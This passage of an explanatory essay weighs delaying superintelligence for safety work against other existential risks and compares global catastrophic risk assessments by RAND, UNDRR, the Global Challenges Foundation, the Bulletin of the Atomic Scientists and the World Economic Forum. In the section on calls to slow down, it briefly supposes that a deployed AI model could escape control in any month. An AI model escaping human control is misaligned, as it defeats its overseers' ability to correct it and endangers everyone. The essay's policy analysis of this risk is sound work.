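| Natural hazards only | 0.0001% | 0.00005 points | 0.00009 points |
| All of McAleese's state risks | 0.003% | 0.0015 points | 0.003 points |
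| State risks and new technologies, spread over a century | 0.09% | 0.045 points | 0.08 points |
| The same dangers, with the new technologies all arriving in one decade | 0.9% | 0.45 points | 0.8 points |

A fall of 1 point justifies delay in every row. If the AI risk is 50%, McAleese's assumption could be about twenty times too optimistic in the third row before delay stopped being justified, but only about twice too optimistic in the last.

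Delay also eventually stops reducing total risk if safety research has diminishing returns. Suppose each year of work removes 2% of the remaining AI risk. That is 1 percentage point at the initial risk of 50%, but only 0.1 points once the risk has fallen to 5%. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.09% a year, waiting would reduce total risk until the AI risk had fallen to about 4%, which would take around 120 years.

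A higher estimate of the other dangers would shorten that wait. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, includes Kenzi Amodei's argument for a higher estimate. Like Miller, she starts from the great filter and the visibility of a rogue AI spreading between the stars. She infers that whatever stops civilisations is more likely to strike before they build superintelligence, and may be something nobody has thought of. Commenters replied that an AI could destroy its makers without then leaving its planet, and that the filter may lie in the distant past. The argument is a reason to be less sure that the other risks are low, but it gives no figure for the table.

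### Counting only people alive today

Delay looks much worse if the aim is to extend the lives of people who already exist. Bostrom (2026) takes this perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and counts ordinary deaths as part of the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a 2.5% annual risk of death, almost 30 times the 0.09% in the table.

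Bostrom also assumes that a successful AI launch would cure ageing and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then give people a longer average life than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. He compares this to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

Delaying AI to make it safer can still make sense, but usually not for long. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% of its value each year, Bostrom's basic formula gives a best delay of zero, compared with the 120 years above. If the risk falls by 10% of its value each year, the best delay is about 9 years for people now alive and 39 years for minimising the risk of extinction.

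These results depend heavily on the cure for ageing. Bostrom accepts that a much longer delay might be best if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside a companion analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. Häggström, who co-edited the *Foresight* issue, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

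His more detailed model is about when to pause. Safety work should go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to become superintelligent, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. For many inputs, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait for months or a few years before full deployment. However, the other risk, *h*, could rise just when waiting is most useful, because such systems might already be helping people make biological weapons, for example.

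Economic models give different results. Bostrom cites a 2020 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster growth could shorten the dangerous period, because richer societies can spend more on safety. This argument works better for state risks than for transition risks, which faster growth brings closer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) treats the two separately. Houlden (2024) extended another growth model, from *The AI Dilemma*, by adding pauses for safety work. In the corrected 2025 version, which fixed an error in the code, some pause was best in some cases.

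### Calls to slow down

In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that slowing the growth of AI's capabilities could buy a year or two for safety work. Gan describes four options from the AI Futures Project:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
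- a rule that companies do AI research only with models that are, say, nine months old
- a limit on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk

In the table's third row, the dangers other than AI add up to a risk of less than 0.2% over two years. To reduce total risk, a two-year delay therefore needs to lower AI risk by only a fraction of a percentage point, so what happens to AI during the delay matters more than the direct risk from the other dangers.

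Gan notes that AI development has state and transition risks of its own. A model already in use might escape control in any month, while training a stronger one is dangerous at any speed. Going slowly spreads the same steps over more months, which adds to the risk of escape and reduces the risk from training only if researchers use the time to make the models safer. The first option would leave a company's safety researchers with no computing power, so most of the benefit would have to come from work done elsewhere. The monthly limit of 1% is looser than it sounds, since a company that stayed exactly at it for a year would run a risk of about 11%, more than Ord's estimate for AI over a whole century.

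Rivals limit how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer halted. A longer pause by the leader alone might do little except change who builds superintelligence first. In Gan's scenario, reducing the risk below a limit of about 1% a month takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and development can take at most 30 months to finish no more than a year late. Meeting both the risk limit and the deadline is impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

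In investment theory, it is usually better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain, but Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race between the United States and China as a contest in which each tries to move first. An agreement between them could allow a longer pause. Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat, that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and that strict enforcement could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

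Such an agreement also needs reasonably good relations between the great powers. McAleese argues that war would make cooperation on AI harder, and that a world suffering from severe climate change might be desperate enough to try risky technology. War and climate change add very little to the existential risk in each year of delay, but they could determine whether governments can delay AI.

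## Assessments that compare the sources

An assessment that covers AI, weapons, pandemics and climate change together would help a government decide how much to spend on reducing each risk. Several institutions have published one, but they rank the risks differently, partly because they asked different questions. They usually describe how the risks affect one another without estimating by how much.

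### The United States assessment

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. The department and FEMA gave the work to a research centre that the policy institute RAND runs for the government. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the Act counts a risk as existential only if it could cause human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would not qualify.

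Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research and estimated probabilities only where they thought the evidence allowed. They put a volcanic super-eruption at about once in 15,000 years, and an impact by an object 3 kilometres across at about once in 10 million years. The estimates they found for nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain.

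They put the probability of warming above 4 °C at less than 1%. This seems low given that Kemp and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the world was on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100, although the two figures may be based on different assumptions about emissions.

They expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade. They say the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI seem to be rising because of human activity, but they cannot tell how much the AI risk is rising. They name four factors behind these changes: technology, global governance, the state of human development and interactions among the hazards. The clearest example of an interaction is AI, which they say amplifies the other three rising risks.

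However, each danger has its own chapter, and the summary of remedies is also organised by danger. It lists food stockpiles under nuclear war and replacement resources for survivors under supervolcanoes, although one food programme might serve both. It also lists missile defence as a way to limit the damage from a nuclear war. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asks nuclear powers to avoid destabilising investments in missile defence and warns that a planned American system will probably fuel an arms race in space. Both could be right, since interceptors might save cities during a war but also make war more likely.

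### Choosing ten hazards out of 302

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council maintain a list of hazards for disaster planners. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), published by UNDRR, examined which of the 302 hazards then on the list could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, where two of the authors worked, paid for the study's literature review and survey.

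The survey went to specialists in groups linked to UNDRR, and the study uses 254 of their responses. Stauffer and colleagues ranked each hazard by the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict said that it could, for a score of 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 people saying yes and 39 saying no. After dropping hazards with fewer than five responses, they kept the ten with the most agreement:

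- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- **Technological:** nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices
- **Social:** international armed conflict and environmental degradation from conflict

The score measures agreement rather than danger, so a hazard that five out of five people picked would rank above one that 25 out of 26 picked. The study defines a global catastrophe as an event that could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's future course. Algal blooms can poison seafood and ruin fisheries, but it is hard to see how they would kill 800 million people. The entries also overlap, since one nuclear war could involve both social hazards and three of the four technological ones.

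The original list had no entries for climate change or AI, and respondents named both as missing. They had disagreed most about environmental hazards, and Stauffer and colleagues suggest that respondents raised climate change because it worsens most of those hazards at once. A flash flood does not threaten the world, so someone rating hazards one at a time could miss the danger of floods, heatwaves and failed harvests becoming more common together. The researchers therefore treat climate change as an amplifier of other hazards. They describe AI as both a transformative process that could make wars and pandemics worse and an existential risk in its own right.

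Stauffer and colleagues then look for features that the worst hazards share, such as spreading by themselves and overwhelming response services. They hope governments can find "circuit-breaker" actions that would stop several kinds of disaster from growing. This approach is useful for handling interactions without probabilities, but governments cannot use the survey to determine which of these actions would save the most lives.

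### Essays and a clock

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) relies on essays by invited experts. The foundation chose five subjects: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. The report does not rank them. Its foreword says that the human-made risks among them "cannot be addressed in isolated silos".

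The strongest support for this in its conclusion is on how AI and weapons interact. Wilfred Wan, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that nuclear and non-nuclear systems are becoming entangled in space and cyberspace, so an attack on a satellite during a conventional war might look like the start of a nuclear strike. Denise Garcia, a political scientist, adds that AI is very hard to constrain once armed forces build it into their command systems.

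The foreword claims more generally that the environment and security are increasingly intertwined. The foundation reports that humanity has now crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, one more than in the assessment described earlier, but this count does not measure how much the damage adds to the risk of war. The foundation also leaves out the risk of a misaligned system escaping human control, because its chapter on AI is about military AI.

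The Doomsday Clock condenses a similar set of dangers into one number. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board sets it each year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the Science and Security Board moved the clock forward four seconds in January 2026, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The accompanying statement discusses nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI.

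The board gives several examples of how the threats interact. AI might help someone design a pathogen that people have no effective defence against. It could also spread disinformation that makes it harder to discuss nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The board calls the rise of autocracies a "threat accelerant", rather than an existential threat in itself, because it hinders cooperation on all the existential threats. In Ord's terms, it would be a risk factor.

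The statement gives reasons for the new setting but no formula, so nobody can convert the four seconds into a probability or divide them among the dangers. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) calls the *Bulletin* a "science-oriented advocacy group", which fits the Clock's purpose of persuading leaders to act.

### The World Economic Forum's two rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks by their likely severity over two years and over ten. The rankings are based on 1,302 responses to the Forum's own survey, collected in August and September 2025 from people in business, universities, government, international organisations and civil society. Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 for each period, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

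| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 12 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of sanctions, trade restrictions and similar tools against rival countries, was the only risk whose severity respondents expected to fall between the two periods. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks so low in the two-year ranking because respondents either consider its dangers distant or count them under other headings, such as war and disinformation. If the second explanation is right, the low rank partly reflects how the Forum divided its list.

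The two-year scores also seem to follow the news. Every environmental risk scored lower than in the previous year's survey, although the *Bulletin*'s statement reports that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached a new high. Respondents may have had good reasons to worry more about trade and war, but that would better explain why the environmental risks fell in rank than why their scores fell.

### How survey answers become a map of risks

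The Forum also publishes a network map, in which each risk is a point and the lines between them show which risks people think trigger others. The World Economic Forum explains how it builds the map:

1. It shows each respondent 10 of the 33 risks, chosen at random.
2. For each of the ten, the respondent picks up to five risks from the full list that it would be likely to trigger.
3. The Forum counts how often respondents made each connection, and leaves out those that fewer than 25% of them identified.
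4. It sizes each point by counting the connections in both directions, as cause and as consequence.

For the 2026 report, 934 people made at least one connection. If they had all answered for all ten risks, about 283 people would have considered each risk. A line would then need about 71 votes, assuming the 25% cut-off applies to the people who saw that risk. Someone picking five of the other 32 risks at random would choose any particular one about 16% of the time, so the cut-off is not far above chance.

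The map shows how many respondents believe in a link, but it doesn't measure how strong the link is. Suppose 40% of respondents say that inequality leads to political polarisation, while 10% say that AI leads to biological weapons. Only the first link would appear on the map, even if the second added far more to existential risk. The limit of five answers also prevents any respondent from naming every serious consequence of a risk that has ten.

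Respondents picked inequality as the most interconnected risk for the second year running, and the Forum describes it as fuelling other global risks. The size of its point can't show that inequality fuels them, because the count includes risks that cause inequality as well as risks that result from it. Both kinds of link may be real, but reducing inequality would prevent other crises only to the extent that inequality causes them.

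Measuring a link requires comparing cases with and without the supposed cause, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. A survey can help researchers choose which comparisons to make. It also costs much less than testing all 1,056 possible one-way links among 33 risks, and no experiment is possible for most of those links.

### Why the rankings disagree

| Assessment | Period | Who judged | Environment | Weapons | AI |
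|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 30 years, with trends for the next 10 | RAND researchers reviewing published work | Climate risk rising | Nuclear risk rising; little evidence on engineered pathogens | Probably rising, by an unknown amount |
| Stauffer and colleagues | No fixed period | Specialists linked to UNDRR | Climate change amplifies other hazards | Nuclear weapons, war and pandemics among the ten hazards | Transforms other hazards; also an existential risk |
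| Global Challenges Foundation | No fixed period | Invited experts | Two of five subjects | One of five subjects | One of five subjects, military use only |
| World Economic Forum, two years | To 2028 | Survey of leaders and experts | Extreme weather 4th; biodiversity loss 26th | Weapons of mass destruction 28th | 30th |
| World Economic Forum, ten years | To 2036 | The same survey | Top three places | Weapons of mass destruction 20th | 5th |
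| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | The present | Its own expert board | A main threat, unranked | A main threat, unranked | A main threat, unranked |

The choice of period matters most for risks that people expect to change. If every risk kept the same yearly probability, a longer period would make all of them more likely to occur but leave their order almost unchanged. The Forum's respondents expect ecological damage and AI to become more dangerous while trade conflicts ease, so their two-year and ten-year rankings differ greatly. The two-year list could help a company plan its supply chains, but it is a poor guide to investing in a forest or a research field, which may need decades of support.

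Economic problems appear in one list and hardly at all in the others because the lists use different thresholds for a serious outcome. The World Economic Forum includes anything that would harm a significant proportion of global output, population or natural resources. Inflation can meet that test, but it would not meet the UN-linked study's threshold of 10% of the world's population, let alone the extinction test in the American law.

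The Forum's scale also does not distinguish a terrible decade from the end of humanity, since the highest score for either is 7. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and will otherwise do little harm, could reasonably give it a low score for *likely* impact. The same person would put AI near the top of a list ranked by probability of extinction, which is where it stands in the expert estimates discussed earlier.

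The choice of respondents probably matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. People from business made up 38% of the Forum's sample and academics 24%, yet these groups broadly agreed about the worst risks over the next two years. Answers differed somewhat by age. Respondents under 30 ranked weapons of mass destruction among the top ten risks over ten years, while the full sample ranked them 20th. All of these respondents came from the Forum's own network, so their agreement does not show that the specialists in the UN-linked survey would have given the same answers.

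### Baum and Barrett's integrated assessment

None of these assessments calculates total risk or compares how different remedies would change it. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) propose a study that would do both, by analysing all the global catastrophic risks together and identifying opportunities to reduce them. Baum and Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, and Fisher cited the 2017 version of their proposal.

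*Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes integrated assessment as a combination of risk calculations and qualitative reasoning. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) wants to use it to set priorities and to weigh cases in which reducing one risk increases another. Nuclear power is one such case, and a specialist in either climate or weapons could correctly assess only half of the problem.

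Analysts would need 112 inputs to compare ten remedies for the six dangers in the American assessment. These are a probability and a severity for each danger (12), the effect of each danger on the probability of every other (30), the effect of each remedy on each danger (60), and the cost of each remedy (10). Allowing for the chance of recovery or for three disasters striking together would require more.

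Only a few of these risks have been measured well. Geological and astronomical records give rough frequencies for eruptions and impacts, but Baum and Barrett (2018) acknowledge in *Global Catastrophes* that global catastrophes are hard to analyse because they are largely unprecedented. Even the much-studied risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia is hard to estimate. Open Philanthropy's (2013) notes on Baum's work describe a detailed model, built with Barrett and Kelly Hostetler, that gives a very wide range of estimates for the yearly probability. Nuclear war could rank near the top or the bottom of a list of risks, depending on which end of such a range is right.

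An integrated assessment could still be useful with poor data if it showed which uncertainties affect a decision. The result of the comparison of resilient food with AI safety depended heavily on how much lasting harm a nuclear war would do, so a funder could pay for research on recovery after a war before trying to refine the other inputs. However, readers might remember only the total, without the ranges behind it.

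### What followed

In addition to the assessment, the American law requires FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to each federal joint operational plan, lead an exercise to test the strategy, and revise it afterwards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem*, written after the Act passed, calls the law a blueprint for other countries but says that no government yet had a systematic effort to understand these risks.

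Some later American policy has gone against the advice of Willis and colleagues, who list safe and trustworthy AI and better pandemic preparedness among the ways to reduce risk. The *Bulletin*'s 2026 statement reports that the Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI safety and that the country's public health infrastructure was rapidly degrading. The Clock has had no obvious effect on arms control either. The board warned in January that New START was about to expire, and the treaty lapsed nine days later.

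UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* held a session on the UN-linked study's implications for research. According to UNDRR's *UN releases updated guide to 282 global hazards*, the new edition of the hazard list focuses more on how hazards trigger one another. Stauffer and colleagues had offered their findings for that update, though other work may have prompted the change.

Assessment and response are most clearly linked for asteroids, where governments agreed in advance on what would trigger action. In January 2025 astronomers gave 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. An impact could have devastated a city but not the world. Because the probability was above the agreed threshold of 1%, the UN notified every member state, and a group of space agencies began to monitor the threat and consider whether to plan a mission. The estimate peaked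 at 3.1% and fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

This system works well on its own because an asteroid's path does not depend on harvests or relations between armies. The Global Challenges Foundation says there is no comparable system for the collapse of the main Atlantic current, which it considers far more likely than an asteroid catastrophe. A threshold for that risk would be harder to agree on. A few weeks of observations settled most of the doubt about the asteroid, but scientists might still disagree about the current's chance of collapse when it is too late to prevent it.
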